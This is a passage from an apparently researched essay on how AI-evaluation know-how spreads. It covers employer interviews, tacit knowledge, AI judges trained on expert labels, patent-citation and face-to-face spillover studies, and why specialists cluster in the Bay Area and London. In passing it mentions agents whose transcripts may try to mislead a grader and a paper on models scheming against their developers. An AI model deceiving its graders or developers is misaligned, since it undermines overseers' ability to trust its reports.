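In 2026, MATS, which prepares people for research jobs in AI safety, published a study of the field's talent needs based on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The study describes research taste as perhaps the "most essential and elusive" skill to develop, and defines it as the ability to find promising directions, choose projects of a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. An evaluator needs much the same ability when choosing a threat and designing a test for it.

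The employers' hiring habits suggest that they can recognise taste more easily than they can describe it. They preferred candidates whom they or trusted colleagues had worked with directly, and gave less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications. Some said that a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. If taste were easy to codify, employers could presumably use a written test instead of observing candidates for three months.

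Employers also reported a shortage of senior people to teach it. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations with money may still be unable to grow. The problem extends to policy work. According to MATS, people cannot learn from reading alone how institutions behave or when a proposal is politically timely. They learn this through mentorship and internships in government.

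The interviews covered AI safety as a whole, not just evaluation, and MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. MATS's role in the field is to match newcomers with mentors, so it also has some interest in the conclusion that mentors are indispensable. "Taste" may partly mean agreeing with the people who already hold the senior jobs. A group in another country might have good reasons to choose different threats but seem to an interviewer in Berkeley to lack taste.

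### Writing the knowledge down

A sceptic can accept most of this and still doubt that tacit knowledge is much of an obstacle. Collins defines relational knowledge as knowledge that people can write down, and elicitation, fault-finding and much of transcript reading are mainly relational. Collins also describes how difficult procedures become routine. Scientists learn to explain things they had been doing without noticing, and engineers eventually package the method so that users need little skill. Evaluators have already begun to share software and guidance.

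Evaluators also have an advantage over the sapphire physicists, because nearly everything in an AI evaluation happens on a computer. An evaluator can save every prompt, setting and action, whereas the physicists could not record in a notebook exactly how much grease was on a thread. Starace, for example, has released the code and configuration files so that others can reproduce the analysis. Such a record would still omit some know-how, such as the experiments the evaluator considered and rejected, but it is far more complete than a journal article.

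Collins recommended that scientific papers state how hard the work had been. His model entry gives how many months it took to get a first result, how many runs failed and how many are still needed on a new sample. Evaluators could do the same for elicitation. As Starace notes, METR's paper on time horizons reports that its staff spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and put less effort into the others. A laboratory that has tried for two days can infer from that figure that it should probably keep going.

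The sapphire case is also the main reply to the sceptic. It shows that relational knowledge can take years to reach people who already have the relevant book, because they don't know which details matter. Evaluators have less time than the physicists did. Sapphire's quality factor stays the same for decades, but developers replace their models within months, and advice on eliciting one model may not suit the next.

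### Handing the judgement to AI systems

If people are slow to write the knowledge down, AI systems might acquire it in some other way. In 2000, Collins used the ability to speak one's native language acceptably as his example of knowledge that passes only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models have since learned to write fluently from enormous amounts of text. Whether or not they have the social understanding Collins had in mind, their success makes it risky to assume that any part of an evaluator's skill is permanently out of reach for machines.

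Some researchers are testing whether AI agents can do work similar to elicitation. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* describes a benchmark in which agents try to improve small language models through further training, using a fixed amount of computing power and no human help. The agents choose their own data and methods, and their scores are averaged across four models and seven tests. In METR's 2024 experiment, further training gave by far the largest gain, so an agent that did it well could replace a scarce kind of expertise. Outside evaluators could use such an agent freely on open-weight models, but on closed models they could use it only as the developer allowed.

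The employers in the MATS study expected automation to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years and to increase demand for judgement. They had found that experienced engineers noticed when an AI system's code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it. AI systems could write a new laboratory's tasks and scaffolds, but the laboratory would still need someone who could tell good ones from bad. The loss of junior jobs would remove one way people learn to do this.

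The most detailed attempt to directly transfer expert judgement comes from outside AI safety. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at the company Forum AI. The team interviewed senior practitioners in different fields for several hundred hours, asking them to explain their reactions to particular AI answers because general principles alone revealed too little. It turned the recurring reasons into written standards. Other experts used these standards to label a set of answers, and the team then adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced their labels.

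The first application was to news, where the judge assessed the quality of sources and political neutrality. Two experts who had not helped write the standards classified sources with an agreement of 0.83 and neutrality with an agreement of 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The written standards had therefore conveyed some of the knowledge to new people, although they were already experts. The AI judge also did well, scoring 0.81 for the type of source and 0.86 for neutrality on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

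The interviews seem to have mattered. Goldfarb and colleagues asked two AI coding agents to devise their own standards from a short description and some examples. The judge built on expert advice had a chance-corrected agreement with the experts of 0.79 in identifying bad sources, against 0.30 and 0.03 for the two agents. The comparison gave the expert method an advantage, since the agents got no expert labels and only one round of revision. The expert-guided judge was worse at ranking whole answers by the quality of their sources, where its correlation with the experts was only 0.37.

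These results suggest that experts can codify much of their judgement, given enough time with skilled interviewers. They don't yet show that the method would work for an agent's transcript, which may record hours of actions and contain a deliberate attempt to mislead the grader. The results also come from a company testing its own product, and the company says that each new field needs new experts and new standards. AI judges do not always agree with human reviewers. Holmes and colleagues, who propose a method for deciding what an evaluation should measure, use AI systems to summarise documents, but only as a complement to conversations with people.

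### Whether frontier evaluators are scarce by nature

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the shortage of expert evaluators will get worse as models improve. In their model, a benchmark score s is a signal of a system's true quality q:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here B is the validity of the benchmark, ε is random error, and ξ is systematic bias, for example from test questions that leaked into the training data. When B falls, random error affects the score more, and the score is a weaker measure of quality.

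A benchmark's validity depends on how well its questions separate the best models from one another. A question does this best when its difficulty, θ, is close to those models' ability, c. If all of them can answer it, or none can, it doesn't help rank them. As c rises, the old questions become too easy and experts have to write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a question, C(θ), rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty. If the cost were θ², for instance, raising the difficulty from 10 to 11 would cost an extra 21 units, and raising it from 20 to 21 would cost an extra 41. Keeping a benchmark useful costs about C(c), so each further gain in model ability adds more to the cost than the last.

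This claim is theoretical, and the scarcity is one of its premises. Esposito and Zhang assume that harder questions are increasingly expensive, and derive from this that a benchmark becomes increasingly expensive when it needs harder questions. They base the assumption on the view that few people combine deep knowledge of a field with experience of AI failures and skill in designing tests. They call this group the "evaluative 1%", a label that they adapted from their earlier theoretical paper and that isn't based on a count.

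They do offer some evidence from micro1, a company that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI systems. In data on more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, the premium over usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for people doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. High pay suggests that such people were scarce at the time, but they may not remain so, because it also encourages others to learn the skill. None of the four fields is AI safety, and writing a hard legal question is only distantly related to running an agent or reading its transcripts.

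The model also ties a question's difficulty to the quality of the human who writes it and leaves out AI assistance. If AI systems can help experts write harder questions, the cost could rise much more slowly or even fall. Goldfarb and colleagues give some reason to expect AI to help with grading, though they didn't test questions at the limit of what AI systems can do.

A weaker version of the scarcity claim does not depend on the cost curve. Collins argued that as long as a science keeps developing, new experiments will pass through a stage in which people can teach some of the skills only in person. On that view, people who understand the newest systems are always scarce, but the shortage eases for each generation of models as evaluators publish what they have learned. A laboratory that relied on documents could become good at testing last year's models, but to test this year's it would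 need contact with people already doing so, or enough time and access to work out how on its own, as the Australian group did with sapphire.

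## Knowledge spillovers: how far know-how travels

A new laboratory that needs contact with experienced evaluators may not have to be in the same city. Economists have studied much the same problem for decades by tracing how knowledge spreads between firms and between universities. They call it a knowledge spillover when knowledge from one person's or firm's work benefits others who did not pay for it.

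### Spillovers and tacit knowledge

A knowledge spillover occurs when someone benefits from another's work without paying for it, whether the knowledge is written or tacit. A laboratory in Seoul that downloads the AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol for free benefits from written knowledge in this way. Tacit knowledge can also change hands without a spillover. If a company paid Irregular's engineers to sit with its staff for a month, the staff would learn things that no manual contains, but this would not be a spillover because the company paid for it.

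Tacit knowledge can spread through visits, and three weeks of them were enough for the Glasgow physicists to learn the sapphire measurement. It is still usually expected to stay mostly local, because people pick it up mainly by spending time with those who have it, which is easier for neighbours. Knowledge that stays local is not necessarily tacit, however, since a published method may spread first among its author's neighbours simply because they hear about it in conversation.

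### Patents that cite their neighbours

*Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1993) looked for spillovers in patents, which cite the earlier patents they build on. Its sample contained 950 American patents from 1975 and 1,450 from 1980, which had received about 10,000 citations by the end of 1989, according to *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2017).

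A simple count of local citations would overstate knowledge spillovers. So many chip designers work in Silicon Valley that they would often cite one another even if distance made no difference. Jaffe and colleagues therefore compared citing patents with control patents from the same technology class that did not cite the original. If 10% of the patents citing a Boston invention came from Boston, and 6% of the controls did, the industry's concentration in Boston would explain the 6%, and the other four percentage points would be evidence of a local spillover. Jaffe and colleagues found that citing patents were more likely than controls to come from the same country, state and especially metropolitan area as the patent they cited. The effect faded as the cited patents aged.

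The result depends on how well the controls are matched. A technology class is broad, so a control patent may belong to a different industry with a different geography, and the comparison would then partly reflect where industries are located. *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers* (Thompson and Fox-Kean, 2005) repeated the exercise with 2,724 patents granted in January 1976 and chose controls from much narrower subclasses. The effects for states and metropolitan areas disappeared, but the effect for countries remained.

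Kwon and colleagues later applied similarly strict matching to much larger samples of patents granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006, with between 38,000 and 81,000 patents in each sample. For 1976, they also found no local effect within the United States under the strictest matching. From 1986 onwards, they found a significant effect at every level, and it grew over time even as the internet made communication cheaper. California and a few other states accounted for much of the growth.

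Thompson (2006), in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, avoided having to choose controls by comparing the citations that inventors supplied with those that patent examiners added to the same patents. Examiners have no particular reason to know what engineers in the inventor's city are discussing. The American inventors' citations were 25% more likely than the examiners' to match the inventor's state or metropolitan area. For example, if 10% of the examiners' citations were local, 12.5% of the inventors' would be.

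Knowledge probably spreads more easily within a city, but the size of the advantage varies with the method and the period, and may also vary with the kind of work. Kwon and colleagues mention a study by Kim, Morse and Zingales of economics and finance articles from 1970 to 2001, which reported that the benefits of local spillovers at top American universities were declining. This result may be closer to the situation of AI safety researchers, who write papers and posts far more often than patents. A local patent citation is also weak evidence that tacit knowledge passed between the two inventors, because patents are public and the citing inventor may only have heard of the document sooner.

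### Chance meetings in Silicon Valley

Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, measured meetings themselves. They used location records from about 50 million American smartphones, collected between September 2016 and November 2017, and identified some 51,500 people who worked for patenting firms within 50 miles of Stanford University. They counted a meeting when people from two different buildings spent at least ten minutes in the same square, about the size of a city block, during the same half-hour. Three people from one firm and two from another in the same café made six meetings. For each pair of workplaces they then calculated

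meeting probability = observed meetings / potential meetings

where a potential meeting is any moment at which phones from both workplaces appear in the data. This corrects for firms whose employees' phones report their location more often.

Firms whose employees met more also cited each other more. But the citation may cause the meeting, as when an engineer finds a useful patent and arranges to meet its inventor. Atkin and colleagues dealt with this by looking at the neighbours of each pair of firms. If people who work next door to firm A often run into people who work next door to firm B, the reason is probably the layout of roads, housing and cafés, which will also bring A's and B's own employees together. They used only neighbours in industries that neither cite nor supply each other, and only meetings more than 5 kilometres from either firm, so that the neighbours' meetings would have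 little to do with what A and B were inventing.

On this estimate, removing a quarter of face-to-face meetings in Silicon Valley would reduce citations between its workplaces by about 8%. If a quarter of office workers stayed at home, meetings would fall by 17% and citations by 5.2%. Results were similar whether the neighbours' meetings took place during or outside working hours, which Atkin and colleagues take as evidence that chance encounters matter as well as planned ones.

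The method is clever, but the phones recorded only that people were near each other, not whether they spoke. Atkin and colleagues acknowledge that Silicon Valley is known for frequent meetings, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. The estimate is also hard to apply to an evaluation group in Nairobi, because it describes firms that lose some of their meetings, whereas such a group might have had almost no meetings with outside evaluators to begin with.

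### Teams that work at a distance

People in different cities can also work on the same project. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, examined 20 million research papers published since 1960 and 4 million patent applications since 1976. They scored each from −1 to 1 for how far it disrupted its field. A paper scores high if later papers cite it but not its references, as if it had replaced them, and low if they cite both. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, and the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017.

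The table gives the share of work with a score above zero.

| | Team in one city | Team far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 28% | 22% |
| Papers, with controls | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| Patents | 67% | 55% |
| Patents, with controls | 58.2% | 56.5% |

In the rows without controls, "far apart" means more than 600 kilometres. Controlling for field, period, team size, members' experience and similar differences removes about six-sevenths of the gap, so distant teams evidently differ from local ones in many ways besides distance. The remaining penalty is small, and distant teams' work received more citations in its first five years, on average, than local teams' work.

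Evidence on how research teams divide tasks is more useful for evaluation. Lin and colleagues collected author contribution statements from 89,575 papers. When the same scientist moved from a local team to a remote one, their chance of helping to conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while their chance of performing experiments hardly changed. Remote colleagues tended to work together on late-stage technical tasks that relied on codified knowledge.

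Junior and senior researchers were also less likely to conceive research together when they worked remotely. In local teams, two authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, however unequal their citation records. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for authors with equal records and 23% when one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other.

An evaluation network could easily divide its work in the same way, with people in London or Berkeley choosing the threats and designing the tests while people elsewhere run them. This would be good enough for many purposes, since repeating a test in a second laboratory mainly requires following the method carefully and consistently. But the remote staff would get little practice in the judgement that employers in the MATS study found hard to teach. After several years, the network might have many more places that can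 run tests but hardly any more that can design them.

### Collaborations that survive distance

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) offers another test of how much closeness matters. It followed the collaborators of 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. Because the deaths were unexpected, a later fall in the collaborators' output likely reflects the loss itself. Their quality-adjusted publications fell by 5 to 8% on average and did not recover.

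"Local coauthors were just as affected by the death as distant ones," Azoulay said in a UC San Diego press release about the research. If the stars had helped mainly through daily conversation, colleagues in the same place should have lost the most. The loss was greater for people who worked on similar topics. Azoulay and colleagues call such a group an "invisible college", whose members work on the same subject but not necessarily in the same place.

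This is good evidence against the idea that spillovers stop at the city limits, but it doesn't show how the collaborations began. All of these people had already written papers with the star, and some were former students who may have spent years in the same laboratory. Someone who trains in London for two years and then returns to Nairobi is in roughly the same position as a distant co-author, unlike someone who has never met an experienced evaluator.

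Scientists who move away provide a similar test. In *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat studied how 9,483 elite life scientists' earlier work was cited at the places they had left. Citations from other scientific articles barely changed, so the articles seem to have remained useful without their authors nearby. Citations from patents fell, possibly because turning a finding into a working device takes more help from the scientist who made the finding. Evaluators also have to get things working, so the patent result may be the better guide for them.

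Easier communication can create new collaborations as well as maintain old ones. BITNET, an early computer network, brought e-mail to American universities at different times during the 1980s. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008), in *Restructuring Research*, combined the connection records with papers from seven leading engineering journals and found that universities in the middle of the rankings gained the most, largely by collaborating more with the top ones. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors connected to universities also patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mainly in teams that had not worked together before.

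The network helped capable institutions that lacked a top position, which is encouraging for evaluators outside the main centres. But collaboration increased most between universities in the same place. Distant pairs also gained, though less, according to an early draft by Agrawal and Goldfarb. E-mail apparently made it easier to keep working with people who were close enough to visit. By analogy, an evaluation group in Oxford might gain more from online contact with the AI Security Institute than an equally good group in Lima would.

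### How AI safety researchers share what they know

AI safety researchers publish much of their work where anyone can read it. They post preprints, which are papers released before peer review, and many also write on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people interested in rationality and AI risk. They do this in large part because it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. A reader in Lima can download a preprint the same day as a reader in Berkeley, and can comment on a LessWrong post.

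Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, but membership is restricted. New members must first earn "significant trust" from existing ones, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. One way to earn that trust is to post good work on LessWrong, which people can do from anywhere. Membership therefore depends on reputation rather than location, although a reputation is presumably easier to build among people one knows.

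Shared drafts and group chats are harder to join, because newcomers have to become known to someone who can invite them. Once invited, a person in Nairobi can take part as fully as one in London, time zones aside. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen applicants for a new team, told Transformer that he could message someone he already knew, but had to vet a stranger from the internet. Preferring people he knows is reasonable for a busy person with a short deadline. If most people in the field share this preference, distance will keep newcomers out of even those conversations held entirely online.

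Some knowledge never reaches a public channel. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote about why safety researchers outside universities don't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. The reasons they gave him included being too busy, not knowing how to write such papers, and "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Knowledge that stays private for reasons like these is relational in Collins's terms.

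Researchers at AI companies may want to publish but be unable to. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, described a review in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and posts for unflattering implications. He said researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass. This is one person's account of one company, but such a review would keep lessons about testing the newest models from everyone outside the company, including people who live nearby.

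People can still carry those lessons with them when they change jobs. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies. METR itself began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the American government's institute. People also share what they have learned with friends and partners. According to Transformer, nearly every AI safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends or colleagues in the same office or at a frontier company. Confidentiality agreements limit what they may tell each other, but a friend can say that an approach is a waste of time without revealing a secret. These conversations are harder to join from another continent than any of the field's other channels.

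### Fellowships and workshops

Fellowships and workshops give people without such friends a way in. They accept applications from strangers and introduce newcomers to researchers they would otherwise have to meet by chance. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (kyungeunlim, 2026) describes a two-day event held in London in March 2026 by the research organisation FAR.AI. The writer, a former physicist, was developing ways to tell whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge or merely stopped expressing it.

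The writer arranged three or four one-on-one meetings a day and asked many people the same technical question. Several asked in return exactly what the measurement was supposed to establish, which was more useful than an answer. Two people separately recommended a third, whose work was very similar to the writer's and who commented on the project as if reviewing a paper. Another researcher suggested a possible collaboration over coffee. The writer considered these conversations more valuable than the talks.

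It is a single account by someone who enjoyed the event, but it gives a good idea of what a newcomer can learn in two days and would struggle to get from documents. It seems that all of the advice could have been written down, but the newcomer didn't know whom to ask, and the people with the answers were unaware that anyone needed them. FAR.AI has held similar workshops in Singapore, Vienna and New Orleans, so participants do not all have to live in a hub. Such a visit could create the kind of tie that Azoulay and colleagues found survives distance.

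Places are scarce, however. The writer had come through a fellowship in Cambridge that accepts fewer than 1% of applicants, and the workshop invited only about 15% of the fellows who applied. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. Selection helped the writer at the workshop, because the other participants assumed that anyone present was worth talking to. The many applicants who are turned away miss this benefit, and they probably depend more on written material if they live far from other researchers.

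The evidence on these channels comes mostly from interviews and personal accounts, which cannot be used to measure how much faster know-how reaches a group in Berkeley than one in Nairobi. A researcher could adapt the method of Jaffe and colleagues by recording when each evaluation group adopts a new elicitation technique and comparing groups near the technique's inventors with similar groups farther away. With so few specialist evaluators, the results would depend on a handful of cases. The researcher would also miss techniques that nobody announces. Atkin and colleagues quote the economist Paul Krugman's remark that knowledge flows "leave no paper trail", which is particularly true of advice given in conversation.

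### The costs of a closed circle

Knowledge also has to reach the hubs, because a group that talks mainly to itself may miss what others already know. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle language, have complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore its publications and "reinvent" its methods. Transformer also quotes a paper on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' wishes. The paper warns that most claims about such behaviour come from a small, overlapping set of authors who all expect very powerful AI soon and may be inclined to over-interpret their results. This is a practical danger for evaluators, who often have to decide when reading a transcript whether an odd action was a mistake or a deception.

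Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also put more than $205 million into AI safety and related work since January 2024, so the article is unlikely to reflect hostility to the field. It also acknowledges that people who know each other well can collaborate quickly, that researchers often share their work without a paywall, and that discussions on LessWrong can be more detailed than those in journals. University departments are becoming more interested in AI safety, which should bring in people from outside the original circle.

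Some evidence from the life sciences suggests that a tight group around a leading figure can discourage outsiders. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 scientists who died early. The star's collaborators published far less in the field afterwards, but people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Their additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, so these outsiders had evidently been capable of good work before. It is uncertain whether anything similar happens in AI safety, since the field has grown quickly and many of its leading figures want more people to join. But an evaluation group with few ties to London or Berkeley might notice mistakes that friends there have learned to overlook in each other's work, provided it has enough access to that work to examine it.

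## Why specialists gather in a few cities

Specialists live near one another partly to exchange know-how and partly because the jobs are there. Employers, in turn, go where they can hire. Economists call this agglomeration, meaning that people and firms gather in one place because each gains from having the others nearby. Once a city has a lead, agglomeration can keep it ahead for decades, even if another city would cost everyone less.

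### Marshall's three causes

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall gave three reasons why industries cluster. Firms and workers share a labour market, so an employer can find people with a rare skill, and someone who loses a job can find another without moving house. Firms share suppliers, who can specialise when they have many customers nearby. Ideas also spread locally, so that "the mysteries of the trade become no mysteries" to people who live among its practitioners.

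In *Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies*, Duranton and Puga (2003) kept Marshall's insights but grouped them by mechanism into sharing, matching and learning. They pointed out that a theory in which big cities help firms find better-suited partners works the same way whether the partners supply labour, parts or ideas. Marshall's three causes could therefore all describe the same mechanism.

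Their simplest example of sharing is an ice hockey rink. A thousand people can use one rink, but they can't each build a rink a thousandth of the size. Sharing also gives firms a wider choice of suppliers. In one of the models that Duranton and Puga present, a sector's output is

Y = L^(1+ε)

where L is the labour that its suppliers employ and ε is greater than zero. If ε is 0.1, doubling the workforce multiplies output by about 2.14, because more workers can support more specialised suppliers, and a wider choice of supplies makes the final producers more productive. This kind of sharing probably matters less to evaluators than to manufacturers. Much of what evaluators buy is software or computing power, which a laboratory in Lima can use as easily as one in London. They do need to be nearby to share offices and secure rooms.

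Matching is likely to matter more. A larger pool of people and jobs improves the chance of a match and its quality. It also protects people who invest in a narrow skill. Someone who spends two years learning to test models for biological risk has little bargaining power in a city with one employer, but in a city with five they can threaten to take another job. Employers also prefer people they already know, which gives job-seekers another reason to live nearby.

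Learning covers the creation, spread and accumulation of knowledge. It is the mechanism most closely tied to tacit skill, but economists have found it the hardest to explain. Puga (2009), in *The magnitude and causes of agglomeration economies*, judged that economists had good models of sharing and matching but did not yet understand learning in cities well enough.

### Whether people achieve more in larger clusters

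Specialists in big clusters may produce more because the cluster helps them, or because the most productive people move there. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) tried to separate these explanations using data on 109,846 American inventors. According to a 2019 working paper by Moretti, they were the most prolific tenth of those who filed patents between 1971 and 2007. For each year, Moretti related the number of patents an inventor filed to the size of the local cluster, meaning the other inventors in the same city and field.

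The analysis compared each inventor's output at times when their cluster was larger or smaller, and controlled for the employer and for conditions in the city that year. A city full of talented people would not by itself produce the result. Leaving out the controls, the estimated relationship was

ln(patents) = 0.0676 × ln(cluster size)

An elasticity of 0.0676 means that a 1% larger cluster is associated with about 0.07% more patents per inventor. Doubling the cluster's size multiplies patents per inventor by 2^0.0676, a gain of just under 5%.

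Something like a local subsidy may both help a firm thrive and attract neighbours, so Moretti needed further evidence that cluster size itself raised output. He followed inventors who moved between cities and reported that their output rose after they joined a larger cluster but not before. In another test, he looked at companies with laboratories in several cities and used their expansion elsewhere, which a local subsidy should not affect, to predict the growth of a local cluster.

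Moretti also examined Rochester, New York, where Kodak employed 51% of the inventors in 1996. Digital photography then destroyed the market for film, and by 2007 the city's cluster had shrunk by about half relative to other cities. Among inventors who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography, output fell by about a fifth relative to similar inventors elsewhere. The main estimate, an elasticity of 0.0676, implies a loss of less than 5% when a cluster halves, so Rochester's inventors may have suffered from a weaker local economy as well as from having fewer inventors nearby.

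In a comment on Moretti's paper, Wiebe (2026) found errors in the tests of movers and of companies with several laboratories. The test of movers did not use the change in cluster size from moving. When Wiebe used it, the effect disappeared, although mistakes in the data about who moved could be hiding a real effect. Because of a programming error, the test of companies calculated changes from one city to the next instead of changes within each city over time. The corrected estimate was not statistically significant.

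The original correlation held in a corrected sample, for which Wiebe, in the appendix to the comment, got an elasticity of 0.0588 instead of 0.0676. But the appendix reverses Moretti's finding that patents from larger clusters are also better. Moretti had added 0.00001 to every citation count because zero has no logarithm. This gave patents without citations a value of about −11.5, so the result depended mainly on whether a patent had any citations. With a more suitable method, Wiebe found that patents from larger clusters received fewer citations each, possibly because large firms in big cities file weak patents for use in lawsuits.

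In the blog post *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe lists ten problems with Moretti's paper, none involving the Rochester comparison, and advises readers not to change their minds much because of the paper. There is also some newer evidence of a causal effect. In *Marshall meets Bartik*, Murata and Nakajima (2026) report that inflows of top inventors affect how much local inventors patent. Their method draws on state taxes to separate cause from coincidence.

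The dispute matters for anyone who wants to spread expertise out. Moretti calculated that if every American city had the same number of inventors in each field, the country would produce about 11% fewer patents. Inventors in small clusters would produce more, but the drop in places like Silicon Valley would be larger. Wiebe found that correcting another error roughly tripled the loss, and that allowing for patent quality brought it back to about Moretti's figure. But there may be no loss if cluster size doesn't cause the difference in output.

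### Why nobody moves first

A simple model can show how a hub keeps its residents. Suppose that a city is worth

V = b·ln(n) − c

to each specialist who lives there. Here n is the number of specialists in the city, b is how much they value one another's presence, and c is the cost of living. The logarithm makes every doubling equally valuable, so going from 50 specialists to 100 is worth as much as going from 400 to 800. Moretti's equation has the same shape.

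In an invented example, b is 10, the hub has 800 specialists and a rival city has 50. A specialist who moves to the rival alone gives up 10 × ln(800/50), or about 27.7, so the rival must be at least that much cheaper for the move to be worthwhile. If 300 specialists move together, the hub has 500 and the rival has 350, and the difference falls to 10 × ln(500/350), or about 3.6.

Now suppose the rival is cheaper by 10. Nobody in the hub would move alone, since saving 10 does not make up for losing 27.7. But if all 800 moved, each would be about 10.6 better off. Economists call this lock-in, when people stay in a worse place because everyone else is there.

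A partial move has more complicated results. The table compares everyone's position before and after 300 people leave, with the same saving of 10.

| Group | People | Change for each | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who move | 300 | +1.7 | +520 |
| Those already in the rival city | 50 | +19.5 | +973 |
| Those who stay in the hub | 500 | −4.7 | −2,350 |
| Everyone | 850 | | −857 |

The movers gain, but the people they leave behind lose more in total. Those left behind would now do better to follow, because they would save 10 and lose only 3.6 by moving. If they all followed, the overall loss would become a gain. If the rival were cheaper by only 3, the movers would have a reason to return.

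The model keeps the cost of living fixed, although rents usually rise as people arrive, and assumes that every colleague is equally useful. It also leaves out any benefit from having groups that think differently. But it does explain why a small event can determine where a cluster forms. Bill Gates and Paul Allen moved Microsoft from Albuquerque to Seattle in 1979 to be near their families, although Albuquerque had the larger software industry at the time. As Moretti recounts, Seattle has since become one of the largest software clusters in the United States.

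A coordinated move usually needs an organiser. In 2022, a number of people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has supplied many AI safety researchers, moved temporarily to the Bahamas. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had its headquarters there, had encouraged them to come. *Where would we set up the next EA hubs* cites this as a sign that many of them would move for good enough reasons, but rejects the Bahamas as a permanent hub. FTX collapsed in November 2022. An organiser can solve the problem of who moves first, but a hub that depends on one sponsor has the same weakness as Rochester.

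### How the Bay Area and London became hubs

Some of the early AI safety organisations came to the Bay Area from elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first groups to work on the dangers of advanced AI, started in Georgia. GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose work led to the creation of the funder Coefficient Giving, started in New York. Both moved west, reportedly to be closer to their own funders. Their moves gave later groups a reason to settle nearby.

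The Bay Area might have become the main hub even without these moves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all develop AI there, and Stanford and Berkeley train many of the people they hire. London has Google DeepMind and, since 2023, the British government's institute. In both cities, evaluators can meet developers in person and recruit people who have worked for them.

The UK AI Safety Institute's 2024 announcement that it would open an office in San Francisco is some evidence that developers are the stronger attraction. The institute is government-funded and based in London, so it had no need to move closer to donors. It probably wanted to be near the developers and the engineers who live around them. If other evaluators want the same, a new hub far from any developer would lack something they value, even if it had a large community of evaluators.

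Shared offices offer the advantages of a hub in one building. Constellation, in Berkeley, houses several organisations and individual researchers, and runs fellowships and workshops. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) provides a similar space in London. Both are among the largest grantees of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which tries to bring more people into work on catastrophic risks. Asya, who works on the team, says it gave away more than $150 million in 2025. A funder of that size could pay for an office, a fellowship and several organisations' salaries in a new city at the same time, which individual specialists can't do.

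Asya also collected accounts of how people had entered the field. Max, a student, came to the Bay Area for a retreat, where another participant offered him a job helping to teach a machine-learning course at Redwood Research. He had expected to stay three days but stayed six weeks. The teaching led to an internship at Redwood, and he took a semester off college to do it. Someone he met during the internship had offered him a job by the time he graduated. Ryan was a physics student who helped run a group at the University of Queensland. He met many of his future colleagues at a workshop in Berkeley and has helped lead MATS since 2022.

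People often become interested in AI safety long before they move to a hub. In a 2023 survey by Asya's team, 25% of 329 respondents named a university group among the four main influences on their careers. The team was partly evaluating its own grants, and most of the people it surveyed already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, but the answers suggest that recruitment can happen in many places even if the jobs are concentrated in a few cities.

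### Rent, visas and those who cannot move

Crowding limits the growth of hubs. Duranton and Puga describe a city's size as a balance between the gains from agglomeration and the drawbacks of crowding, such as expensive land and long commutes. These drawbacks affect people differently. A recent graduate can rent a room in Berkeley for a year, but someone in mid-career may have a mortgage, children at school and a partner with a job.

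Visa rules exclude others altogether. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, a plan for starting hubs in new cities, says that many people cannot enter the field because they lack the money to move or a passport that would let them live in the United States, Britain or the European Union. These people may be as capable as those who do move, but employers in the hubs don't find out because such candidates don't apply or can't accept an offer.

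Specialists who leave may weaken the places they come from. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers work abroad, and note that companies in rich countries offer salaries and resources that organisations in the Global Majority can't match. The estimate covers AI in general, and there seems to be no equivalent for safety. The model illustrates how departures can lead to more departures. If ten of the 50 specialists in the rival city leave for the hub, the remaining 40 each lose 2.2, which gives them a stronger reason to leave. The 800 people in the hub each gain only about 0.1.

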